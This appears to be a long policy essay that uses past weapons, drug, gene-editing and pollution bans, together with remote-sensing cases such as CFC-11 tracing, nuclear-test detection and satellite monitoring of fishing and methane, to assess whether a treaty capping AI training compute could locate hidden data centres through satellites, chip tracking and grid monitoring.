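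Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and foreign ships had carried them all away by the following summer. But the attacks continued, and investigators blamed the Syrian government for using sarin and chlorine against its own people in 2017 and 2018. Chlorine is especially hard to control because water companies everywhere use it, so a country can legally own tonnes of it.

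In Syria, the monitors identified the chemical weapon and the culprit. Russia, Syria's ally, responded by vetoing the renewal of the joint investigation that had blamed the Syrian government. The United States launched missiles at Syrian bases and laboratories, and in 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights, but neither measure removed the remaining weapons.

That became possible only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. In May 2026 the OPCW disclosed that its staff and the new authorities had found chemical weapons that the old government never declared, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026). Inspectors had suspected for years that the original declaration was incomplete, but they needed a cooperative government to find the weapons. In July the organisation restored Syria's vote. By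 September Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

The convention allows any member with such suspicions to demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, at short notice and with no right of refusal. No member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. A government that asks for an inspection and finds nothing looks foolish, and it may have to accept one in return.

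Russia's case also shows the risk of counting only declared stocks. Russia finished destroying its 40,000 declared tonnes of chemical weapons in September 2017. Less than six months later, somebody poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury with Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence. A few grams are enough for an assassination, and no inspection system could reliably find such a small amount.

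### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

Soviet leaders signed the treaty and then expanded their programme. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that also made vaccines and medicines. At its height, the programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

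The clearest clue came by accident, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in April 1979. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, while American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory. Some American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, and the argument lasted more than a decade. After Soviet rule ended, researchers could interview families and map where the victims had been. They found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the same day.

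Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme from a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes and fled to Britain in 1989. Britain and the United States then raised the matter privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, whose reforms they did not want to endanger. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, but Russia never opened its military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors.

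Inspectors might have caught the violation sooner, since they would have had grounds to visit institutes with far more fermenting capacity than a vaccine maker needs. But a laboratory can grow dangerous bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon, and can clean out a fermenter in hours. Governments spent six years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing American biodefence work and trade secrets, another example of the transparency-security trade-off.

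### Drugs

Drug prohibition should be the best test of whether policing alone can enforce a ban. Three UN treaties limit a long list of drugs to medical and scientific use, and nearly every country enforces the limits with wiretaps, informers, border searches and prison. About one in five prisoners worldwide is held for a drug offence.

In its 2025 report, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that 316 million people used an illegal drug in 2023, or 6 percent of people aged 15 to 64, up from 5.2 percent ten years earlier. The office estimated cocaine production in 2023 at a record 3,708 tonnes, about a third more than in 2022. Police and customs seized 68 percent more cocaine in 2023 than in 2019, while estimated production more than doubled.

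The figures for drug use come from surveys, in which people may lie, and 244 million of the users took cannabis, which several countries have legalised. Prohibition probably does limit drug use. Far more people drink alcohol, and many more would probably take cocaine if it were legal. But a ban that left 25 million users, as the ban on cocaine does, would be useless against one of Bostrom's black balls.

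The ban on cocaine is hard to enforce mainly because smuggling is profitable, not because monitoring is poor. UN analysts map Colombia's coca fields from satellite images every year. Suppose a kilogram of cocaine costs a smuggler $2,000 in Colombia and sells for $30,000 in the United States. If police seize half of all shipments, the smuggler has to buy two kilograms for each one that arrives, which raises the cost of each delivered kilogram to $4,000. The extra $2,000 is less than a tenth of the sale price. When police arrest a smuggler, the same profit attracts a replacement.

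The legal side of the system works far better. Farmers in Australia, India and Turkey grow opium poppies for painkillers under licence, and their governments report production to a UN board. As with nuclear safeguards, accounting for declared goods is much easier than finding undeclared ones.

Afghanistan is an exception. The Taliban banned poppy growing in April 2022, and by 2023 the area under poppy had fallen by 95 percent. It was still about that low in 2025. The government used few cameras or databases. It destroyed crops and made farmers afraid to plant. Poppy fields are easy to see from the ground, and the government did not have to worry about courts or elections. The ban took more than a billion dollars a year from some of the world's poorest farmers. The UN drugs office has since reported more trafficking in the region of synthetic drugs, which can be made indoors, out of sight.

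### He Jiankui and edited embryos

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had helped create the first babies with edited genes. He had used CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen point, on embryos from couples in which the man had HIV. He aimed to disable the gene for CCR5, a protein HIV uses to enter cells. Twin girls had already been born, and a third child followed in 2019.

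Chinese guidelines had forbidden implanting gene-edited human embryos since 2003, but they carried no clear criminal penalties. He Jiankui's team forged an ethics approval and had other men take blood tests in place of the fathers, whose HIV would have barred them from fertility treatment. This deceived the hospitals, but several foreign scientists knew of the plan, and at least one knew of a pregnancy months before the announcement. None of them alerted the public. A journalist found the experiment in a register of clinical trials and broke the story the day before He's team had planned to reveal it.

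A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and fined him 3 million yuan. Two colleagues received shorter sentences. China later made it a specific crime to implant an edited embryo.

Punishing He Jiankui may deter the next researcher, but it could not undo the births. He was also unusually easy to catch because he wanted to be famous, and had registered the trial, hired a publicist and prepared videos. A private clinic that edited embryos for rich clients would have no such reason to reveal itself, and the children would look like any others. AI Impacts counts one researcher who has genetically modified humans, but that count includes only researchers who told people about it.

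Low demand for embryo editing has probably helped the ban more than surveillance has. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have a clinic test their embryos and choose a healthy one, which is legal in many countries and much safer than editing. But in 2025 several American start-ups announced that they would research embryo editing, and one that could promise taller or cleverer children might attract clients for whom testing is not enough.

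### Technologies that stalled with little surveillance

Some technologies have stalled without a ban or much surveillance. Heninger uses them to argue that ordinary institutions can restrain AI. They are real examples of restraint, but in each case something besides regulation also helped hold the technology back.

Nuclear power is the largest case. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that reactors would supply 55.8 percent of American electricity by 2000. They have supplied about 20 percent since the late 1980s. AI Impacts blames the shortfall on a "regulatory ratchet" in which each new safety rule raised costs and none were removed, until new plants were uneconomical. It says no new plants were built between 1978 and 2023, but concedes in a footnote that this isn't quite fair, since one reactor begun in 1973 opened in 2016.

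Regulation was only one cause of the decline in American reactor construction. American demand for electricity had been doubling about every ten years, but its growth slowed sharply after the oil crisis of 1973. Rising interest rates made it more expensive to finance plants that took ten years to build. Utilities were already cancelling orders before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 turned much of the public against reactors. France used similar technology in the same decades and now gets around two thirds of its electricity from it, so the technology itself did not make high American costs inevitable. French leaders wanted independence from imported oil and had a state-owned utility to build the plants. It seems that both strict rules and weak demand were necessary to produce the American decline.

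Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Researchers have published many computer studies of it, so AI Impacts goes too far in writing that opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even research. But opponents did stop outdoor experiments, including a Harvard balloon project that was abandoned in 2024 after objections from environmental groups and the Saami people of northern Scandinavia. Much of this was due to stigma, which affects university scientists because they need grants, permits and their colleagues' approval. Stigma had less effect on the American start-up Make Sunsets, which released balloons carrying a little sulphur dioxide in Mexico in 2022 without asking anybody. The Mexican government learned of this from the company's publicity and announced a ban.

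In a vaccine challenge trial, doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine faster. Researchers run such trials for malaria, typhoid and influenza, and British researchers infected 36 volunteers with the coronavirus in 2021, so AI Impacts overstates the case when it says that regulators have reduced these trials almost to nothing. But the British study began after the first COVID-19 vaccines were in use, so caution did keep the method from being used when it could have saved the most time. AI Impacts also says that Russia and China approved vaccines earlier under looser rules and got less effective ones, but the Russian example is doubtful because a published trial of Sputnik V reported 91.6 percent efficacy.

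Rules against challenge trials and nuclear power need hardly any surveillance, because anyone who breaks them has to come forward to benefit. A company would gain nothing from a secret challenge trial, since regulators must accept the results before it can sell the vaccine, and a power company can't hide a reactor from its customers. Drug dealers and weapons programmes can benefit in secret, because a dealer needs only a few discreet customers and a weapons programme needs none. With AI, it depends on the use. A company that sells access to a forbidden model has to advertise it, but a laboratory or an army can use one internally without telling anybody.

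### What the record leaves out

These cases are limited as evidence because they exclude violations that stayed secret. For example, the IAEA's board found six states in breach. If a violation has a probability p of coming to light, those six cases imply about 6 × (1 − p)/p hidden ones.

| Chance that a violation comes to light | Hidden violations implied by six known ones |
|---|---|
| 75% | 2 |
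| 50% | 6 |
| 25% | 18 |

Known cases are not enough to tell which row is right. A better check is to look at what outsiders found when a government fell or lost a war and they could search the country. This happened in Iraq in 1991 and 2003, in Russia after the Soviet collapse, in Libya in 2011 and in Syria after 2024. In four of the five cases, people found banned weapons or programmes that the government had hidden from the monitors, such as shells filled with mustard gas in Libya. The exception was Iraq in 2003, where the feared programmes did not exist. Five cases are very few, and they are far from typical because all four governments were already under suspicion, but the monitors still did badly in them.

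Governments may also have banned mainly what they could easily give up. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 partly because his advisers thought they added little to the arsenal of a country with nuclear weapons. Armies had found chemical weapons clumsy against troops with masks. The five states with the strongest claim to nuclear weapons exempted themselves from the ban on acquiring them. If so, the successful bans are weak evidence of whether a ban would work on a technology that governments badly want, as many now want advanced AI.

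There are too few earlier bans to show why some held and others failed. Nuclear reactors are expensive, unpopular and easy to see, while drugs are cheap, popular and easy to hide, so these examples fit an explanation based on cost as well as one based on visibility.

Two findings hold despite these doubts, because hidden violations could only strengthen them. Large secret programmes can last for years under a ban, even with tens of thousands of staff. When monitors catch a violator, enforcement often stalls because a powerful state protects the violator or the alternatives look worse, as happened with the Soviet Union, North Korea, Syria and Iran. A more hopeful third finding is that bans hold best where violators gain little in secret. This is plausible but less certain, because a few undetected successes in private clinics would be enough to weaken it.

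## How well remote instruments detect banned activity

Governments can keep inspectors out, as Iraqi guards did at a camp for three days and Iran has done at its tunnels for more than a year, but they have much less control over gases, vibrations and radar echoes that leave their territory. Instruments in orbit or in neighbouring countries can detect these without access to the site, so they can help monitor a country that refuses inspections. However, they miss signals below their detection thresholds, and nobody is obliged to act on what they find.

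### A banned gas in the air

Manufacturers once used a gas called CFC-11 to make insulating foam. High in the atmosphere it releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, phased out production of CFC-11, and by 2010 no country was supposed to make it for uses that let it escape. Old foam still leaks the gas, so scientists expected emissions to decline slowly as the gas left in the foam ran out.

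Stations in remote places measure how much of the gas the air contains. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, reported that the concentration fell by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. A simple balance turns such a trend into an estimate of emissions:

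emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed

The air holds very roughly 5,500 gigagrams of CFC-11 (a gigagram is 1,000 tonnes). A molecule lasts 57.5 years on average, so about 96 gigagrams break down each year. The total therefore falls by 42 gigagrams a year, or 0.8 percent, if people emit 54 gigagrams, and by 29, or 0.5 percent, if they emit 67. Using a fuller version of this calculation, Montzka and colleagues estimated that emissions rose by 13 ± 5 gigagrams a year, from 54 ± 3 in 2002–2012 to 67 ± 3 in 2014–2016.

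Winds carrying less CFC-11 up to the heights where it breaks down explain part of the slower decline, but two observations suggested that emissions had also risen. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres grew by half, which happened in the team's simulations only when emissions rose. And after 2012, autumn air in Hawaii that was rich in CFC-11 also tended to be rich in other industrial gases from eastern Asia. Because winds contributed to the slowdown, the team warned that its estimate of the rise in emissions might be as much as 50 percent too high. Old foam was an unlikely source, because it would have had to leak twice as fast as it did 15 years earlier, so the remaining explanation was new, secret production.

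This method could detect only large violations. With an uncertainty of 5 gigagrams (5,000 tonnes), a factory that leaked 1,000 tonnes a year would have been too small to detect. The method was also slow, since emissions rose after 2012 and the paper came out in May 2018.

Finding the source took stations closer to it. Rigby and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used frequent readings from Gosan, on a South Korean island, and Hateruma, in southern Japan. For each reading, a computer model uses weather records to follow the air backwards in time and works out where it recently passed near the ground. This shows how much a given emission from each region would have added to the reading. One reading cannot identify the source, but many readings under different winds can:

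reading = background + (effect of region A × emissions from A) + (effect of region B × emissions from B) + …

In an invented example with two regions, each gigagram a year from region A adds 2 parts per trillion at the station on Monday, and each gigagram from region B adds 1. On Tuesday the wind shifts, and the figures are 1 and 3. If the station measures 12 parts per trillion above background on Monday and 11 on Tuesday, A must emit 5 gigagrams a year and B must emit 2. Real models have many more regions and imperfect wind data, so they produce a range of plausible answers.

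According to Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, Rigby and colleagues found that eastern China emitted 7.0 ± 3.0 gigagrams more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That was roughly half of the estimated global rise, or all of it if the global estimate was double the true figure. Nobody could locate the source of any remaining increase, because much of the world has no monitoring station downwind of it.

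The readings could identify the provinces the emissions came from, but people had to find the factories. In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam companies, and 18 of them in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11. Chinese authorities closed some illegal plants, according to The Conversation (2019). *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021) estimates that emissions from eastern China were down to 5.0 ± 1.0 gigagrams a year by 2019, compared with about 7.2 in 2008–2012. A companion study led by Montzka estimated global emissions at 52 ± 10 gigagrams in 2019, about the same as before the rise.

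This is probably the best example of remote monitoring helping to restore a ban. The timing suggests that publicity and police work brought emissions down, though nobody can rule out other causes. China also had good reasons to cooperate, because the violators were private firms saving money on foam and the government gained little by protecting them. A state making the gas for its own army would presumably have responded differently.

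### A suspected nuclear test

The monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 already operates, although the treaty is not yet in force because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so. The CTBTO, which runs the network, counts 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337 (CTBTO, 2026).

The full plan includes 170 seismic stations, which record vibrations in the ground. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, while an earthquake makes two blocks of rock slide past each other, so explosions usually produce stronger compressional waves, relative to their shear waves, than earthquakes do. Eleven hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the oceans, where it travels so far that a few stations are enough. Sixty infrasound stations detect very low-pitched sound in the air.

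These three methods can show that something exploded, but a large chemical explosion can look the same as a nuclear one. To find evidence that an explosion was nuclear, 80 radionuclide stations and 16 laboratories look for radioactive particles and gases. Xenon is especially useful because it can seep out of an underground test and does not react with the rock. Analysts trace it back with the same kind of wind model they used to find the source of the CFC-11. After North Korea tested a bomb with a yield under one kiloton (the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT) in October 2006, seismic stations located the explosion within hours. About two weeks later, a station in northern Canada detected xenon consistent with a release from the test site. But xenon does not always escape, and plants that make medical isotopes also release it.

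The CTBTO says the network can currently identify tests with a yield of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. The threshold is much lower at some old test sites, where analysts can compare a new signal with recordings of past explosions. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, cites an estimate of a few tonnes or less.

A country can try to muffle a nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a ban were worried about this in 1963. The best result on record, in a salt dome, made an explosion look 70 times smaller. For hard rock, the US National Academies of Sciences estimated that the explosion would look 20 to 40 times smaller.

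On 6 February 2026, the US official Thomas DiNanno accused China of testing a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020 and of muffling it in this way. CTBTO responded that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear weapon test. China's ambassador in Vienna cited this response as a rebuttal, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). On 17 February, another US official, Christopher Yeaw, gave the time and a magnitude of 2.75 and argued that the signal was not consistent with an earthquake, as reported in ThePrint's *‘Not consistent with earthquake’* (2026). The same day, CTBTO disclosed that its stations had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart. It said the events were far too weak for their cause to be determined from these data alone.

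A rough calculation shows why the dispute is so hard to settle. For tests in hard rock, seismologists have used the formula

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

A magnitude of 2.75 then corresponds to about 5 tonnes. If a cavity in granite muffled the explosion by a factor of 20 to 40, the real yield was about 110 to 220 tonnes. These figures are approximate because the formula comes from much larger tests, but they show that the American account is physically possible. An earthquake is also possible. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found strong compressional waves, as an explosion would produce, but noted that earthquakes can look similar when only one good station has recorded them. It could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

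More sensitive seismic stations would help only up to a point. Lowering the detection threshold by one magnitude brings in about ten times as many earthquakes, and analysts have to distinguish any nuclear test from all of them.

An inspection might settle the matter, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force. Even then, an inspection area may not extend more than 50 kilometres in any direction. The coordinates CTBTO published for the two events are about 59 kilometres apart, so inspectors would have to choose one place or ask for two inspections. The xenon from 2020 would also have decayed long ago, so they would probably have to drill.

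The monitoring network is good at catching a country's first ordinary bomb test but much worse at catching small experiments by an experienced nuclear power such as China, which has carried out 45 known tests. According to Liang, the National Academies concluded that undetected tests under 100 tonnes could help a country check a weapon's safety or develop simple low-yield bombs, and that tests between 100 tonnes and a kiloton could help it improve its designs.

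The network also depends partly on stations hosted by the countries it monitors. According to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, the US State Department complained in 2020 that China had blocked access to data from its seismic sensors. The accusation that China violated the testing moratorium has also become an argument for testing. President Trump had said in October 2025 that the United States would resume tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, and China called the accusation a pretext for doing so.

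### Fishing boats without public tracks

Large ships carry transponders that broadcast their identity and position, mainly to prevent collisions, and satellites can receive the signals. A captain who wants to fish in forbidden waters can turn the transponder off. Radar satellites can still find the boat, even at night and through cloud, because they send out microwaves and record the strong echo from a metal hull.

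Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, compared radar images of the world's coastal waters from 2017 to 2021 with ships' transponder signals. They counted a vessel as untracked if it appeared in an image where no transponder was broadcasting. Radar does not show whether a ship is fishing, so they trained software to estimate this from the ship's size and surroundings. They concluded that 72 to 76 percent of industrial fishing vessels do not appear in public tracking data, compared with 21 to 30 percent of transport and energy vessels.

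The satellite radar survey detected nearly all vessels longer than 50 metres and about 80 percent of those between 25 and 50 metres, but a much lower share of smaller ones. It covered only coastal waters, and only when a satellite passed over. Public tracking data suggested that Asia and Europe had similar amounts of fishing, but about seven in ten of the fishing vessels that radar detected were in Asia and only one in ten were in Europe.

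An untracked boat may be operating legally. Many countries do not require transponders on fishing boats, and some use private tracking systems that the researchers could not see. A coast guard that treated every untracked boat as a poacher would have a great many false positives.

The evidence is much stronger where nearly all foreign fishing is forbidden. UN sanctions have barred North Korea from selling fishing rights since 2017. *Illuminating dark fishing fleets in North Korea* (Park et al., 2020) combined transponder data, radar, daylight photographs and night images of the bright lamps that squid boats use. It found more than 900 vessels of Chinese origin in North Korean waters in 2017 and more than 700 in 2018. The satellites could locate the boats, but stopping them still required a ship and legal authority.

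From 2014, Indonesia's government banned foreign fishing boats, seized violators and sank hundreds of boats, often in front of cameras. *Rapid and lasting gains from solving illegal fishing* (Cabral et al., 2018) used satellite data to estimate that foreign fishing fell by more than 90 percent. Satellites helped measure this decline, which the government achieved with patrol boats and explosives.

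### Methane alerts that few people answer

Methane is a strong greenhouse gas that leaks from oil and gas equipment, coal mines and landfills. Releasing it is usually legal, so the methane case tests how people respond to detection rather than testing a ban.

Satellites find methane because it absorbs certain wavelengths of infrared light. Sunlight that reflects off the ground and passes through a plume reaches the instrument with less of those wavelengths. Analysts estimate the mass of gas in the plume and then how fast it is leaking:

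leak rate = mass of the plume × wind speed ÷ length of the plume

If a plume holds one tonne of methane, is 3 kilometres long and drifts at 3 metres a second, the gas takes 1,000 seconds to travel its length, so the source is leaking 3.6 tonnes an hour. An error in the wind speed changes this estimate by the same proportion. The best commercial satellites can find leaks of roughly 100 to 200 kilograms an hour in good conditions, but an instrument that maps the whole planet daily may need a leak of about 25 tonnes an hour to identify a single source.

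The UN Environment Programme runs an alert system that uses more than 30 satellite instruments. Software picks out possible methane plumes, and analysts check each one before an alert goes out. The software lets them process 12 to 15 times more data, according to UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026). They aim to notify the government or company within 15 days.

Most methane alerts go unanswered. In 2024 UNEP reported that only 1 percent received a response. The response rate rose to 12 percent of 3,500 alerts in the 2025 report, according to Reuters' *Super-warming methane gas is being tackled too slowly* (2025), and had reached 13 percent by July 2026, according to Global Issues' *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026). UNEP wants countries to investigate and fix 80 percent of major leaks by 2030, but only ten have reached that level.

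The number of repairs is smaller still. By November 2026, people had fixed 46 major sources in 13 countries, according to Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026). *Three years of UNEP's Methane Alert and Response System* (2026), by Irakulis-Loitxate, Demeter and colleagues on UNEP's own team, counted about 1,500 sources behind 5,600 plumes, so people have fixed roughly 3 percent of the sources. The repairs equal under 1 percent of the more than 5,000 alerts, but that figure understates the repair rate because one leaking site can set off many alerts.

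Many of the rest may not need a repair, and some repairs will take months or years. Where governments and companies replied, most plumes came from short releases that regulators had permitted, such as planned maintenance or emergency venting. However, the team had explanations for only about 170 sources, and companies with good explanations may be more likely to reply.

Some governments also lack the technical means to respond, as New Energy World reports. An alert carries no penalty, so an operator who ignores it usually loses only the gas. The European Union had planned to make importers of oil, gas and coal meet methane rules, which would have given foreign producers a commercial reason to act. It decided in November 2026 to postpone the rules, according to The Brussels Times' *COP31 collapse* (2026).

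More satellites would do little about the low response rate. If the number of alerts doubled and people still answered 13 percent of them, the number answered would double. Raising the response rate to 80 percent, with no new instruments, would multiply the number answered by about six.

### Which signatures are useful

| Activity | What leaves the site | Lawful or natural events that look similar | Who has to act |
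|---|---|---|---|
| Making CFC-11 | A gas that lasts for decades | Leaks from old foam | National police |
| Testing a nuclear weapon | Vibrations, sometimes xenon | Earthquakes, mine blasts, isotope plants | Other governments |
| Illegal fishing | Radar echoes, bright lamps | Licensed boats without transponders | Coast guards |
| Leaking methane | A plume that absorbs infrared light | Permitted venting | The company or its regulator |

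Remote detection works best when violators cannot break a ban without producing a detectable signal. If a fishing boat turns off its transponder, remote instruments can still detect its hull. A bomb maker can muffle a test only by digging a huge cavity and hiding the rubble from satellites.

The signal also has to be one that legal activity rarely produces. Illegal CFC-11 production was easier to identify because almost nobody had a legal reason to make the chemical, so scientists only had to rule out emissions from old foam. Instruments detect plenty of methane emissions and fishing, but it is hard to tell which of them are illegal.

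Delays in detection matter more when the signal is short-lived. CFC-11 stays in the air for decades, so scientists could use their old measurements to discover the violation five years late. Xenon's signal fades much sooner, so nobody can now collect the xenon that might have escaped from Lop Nor in June 2020.

Some dangerous activities release almost nothing that remote instruments can detect. A small laboratory can grow a pathogen in a sealed room without producing a distinctive gas or vibration, whereas a large AI data centre at least gives off heat.

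## Estimates of whether hidden AI computing could be found

A data centre turns almost all of its electricity into heat, which is removed by chillers, fans or cooling towers, usually outdoors. Outsiders can look for this equipment in satellite images and for the electricity use on the grid. Whether they could enforce a ban this way depends on the size of the smallest sites it covers, and the most detailed proposal covers very small ones.

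### The 2025 draft agreement

The proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that would halt progress towards it, possibly for decades. The treaty sorts training runs by training compute:

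| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Authorities must approve and monitor the run |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |

The treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations is low enough that it would have forbidden two open-weight models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious number because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better methods will get more out of the same number of operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including this one. The other three that include a ceiling set it higher, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷.

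Anyone who owned a cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it at a monitored site. Inspectors would have continuous physical access until engineers developed monitoring devices that both sides trusted. People could keep using existing models, as in the regime Barnett describes. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each would also use its own intelligence agencies to check on the other.

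The authorities would have to track down existing chips as well as follow new ones. New chips are easier to follow because very few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If inspectors followed every chip from the factory, they would need to find the hidden stock only once, when the agreement began. Old chips would still matter even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because the number of chips a secret project needs does not depend on the world's supply.

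The treaty also restricts some research. It provides for sanctions and, if those fail, for disrupting a forbidden project. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments currently lack the political will to sign it.

### How size affects what satellites can see

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, divide enforcement into supervising known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They conclude that as sites get smaller, finding hidden chips is the first of these to become unworkable.

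A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and can fit into 2,000 square metres. Engineers normally cool a site of that power with large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers, which look odd on a small building. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A site that draws a tenth as much power can use the same air-cooled chillers as hospitals and supermarkets. An installation of 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre container and uses ordinary packaged air conditioning.

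The last column of this table shows how long each site would take to reach the treaty's ceiling if every chip performed 10¹⁵ operations a second and ran at 40 percent of capacity.

| H100-equivalents | What satellites can see | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very large cooling equipment | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | Cooling equipment that is unusual for the building's size | 3 days |
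| 1,000 | Chillers like those on many other buildings | 29 days |
| 100 | Nothing distinctive | 9½ months |
| 16 | Nothing distinctive | 5 years |

A site too small for satellites to recognise could therefore break the ban within a month.

The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit of satellite detection is thin. It comes from a single program, Joshua Clymer's data-centre detector, which found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the four below. Nobody had tried to hide any of these sites. Koopmanschap and Barten note that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can. They also think an owner might be able to hide a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger one would be difficult to hide.

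Sales records narrow the search but miss many chips. Public researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would trace much of the remainder and leave roughly a million unaccounted for. If one owner held all of those, they would fill a hundred sites, each barely large enough for satellites to recognise. Smuggled chips are especially hard to trace through sales because they may leave no formal record.

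### What public researchers have found from orbit

The research group Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the share covered at 15 percent, at 13 American sites, though some press accounts mistakenly report that figure as the share missing. Coverage has therefore roughly tripled in 13 months.

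The missing 54 percent includes sites that are not hidden, and partly reflects how much a small group has had time to document. Epoch AI mostly starts with the largest sites and leaves out most of those that opened before 2024. The database is also weak evidence that outsiders could find a secret site, because the researchers usually begin with a company announcement, a news story or a planning document and then look for the building. For example, they read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, searched satellite images of the county, and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. A secret project would not be announced, but researchers might still find it while looking for another site nearby. They came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for one of Meta's in Ohio.

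Once analysts have found a site, they can estimate its size fairly well from satellite images. AI data centres have outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation, and the number and size of the cooling units show roughly how much power the chips use. At Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, seven cooling towers implied a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a permit. But Amazon's standard buildings can house tens of thousands of its AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside, so satellites cannot be assumed to detect every site above 10 megawatts.

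Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a harder case because US export controls target the company. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. They excluded one zone because it had too little cooling for powerful AI chips. In the other two, they counted the cooling units on four apparently complete buildings and estimated that the buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computing equipment. They concluded that three of the four were in use, based on signs such as what seemed to be water vapour rising from a tower at one building and coloured "ghosts" around some fans, which showed that the blades were moving.

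The estimate for the three buildings is based on Huawei's sales, because the chips could not be seen. It is about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these have the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

Satellite images also showed construction well before the data centre was running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* records that workers began clearing land in October 2023 and that the first building was running by June 2025, 20 months later. Learning who uses a site is harder. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes another Chinese data centre, with an estimated 108,000 H100-equivalents, whose chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

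Finding a large data centre also does not show whether it obeys the ban, so someone would still have to monitor the chips from inside. If Horinger has 81,000 H100-equivalents and runs them at 40 percent of capacity, it could perform 10²⁴ operations in under nine hours. Even at the low end of the estimate, the same number of operations would take less than a day.

### Finding small sites on the electricity grid

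Electricity meters can help find much smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that a site with 16 H100s, the largest that could go unregistered under MIRI's treaty, uses about 26 kilowatts including cooling. That is as much as 20 American households use, and the site draws it day and night.

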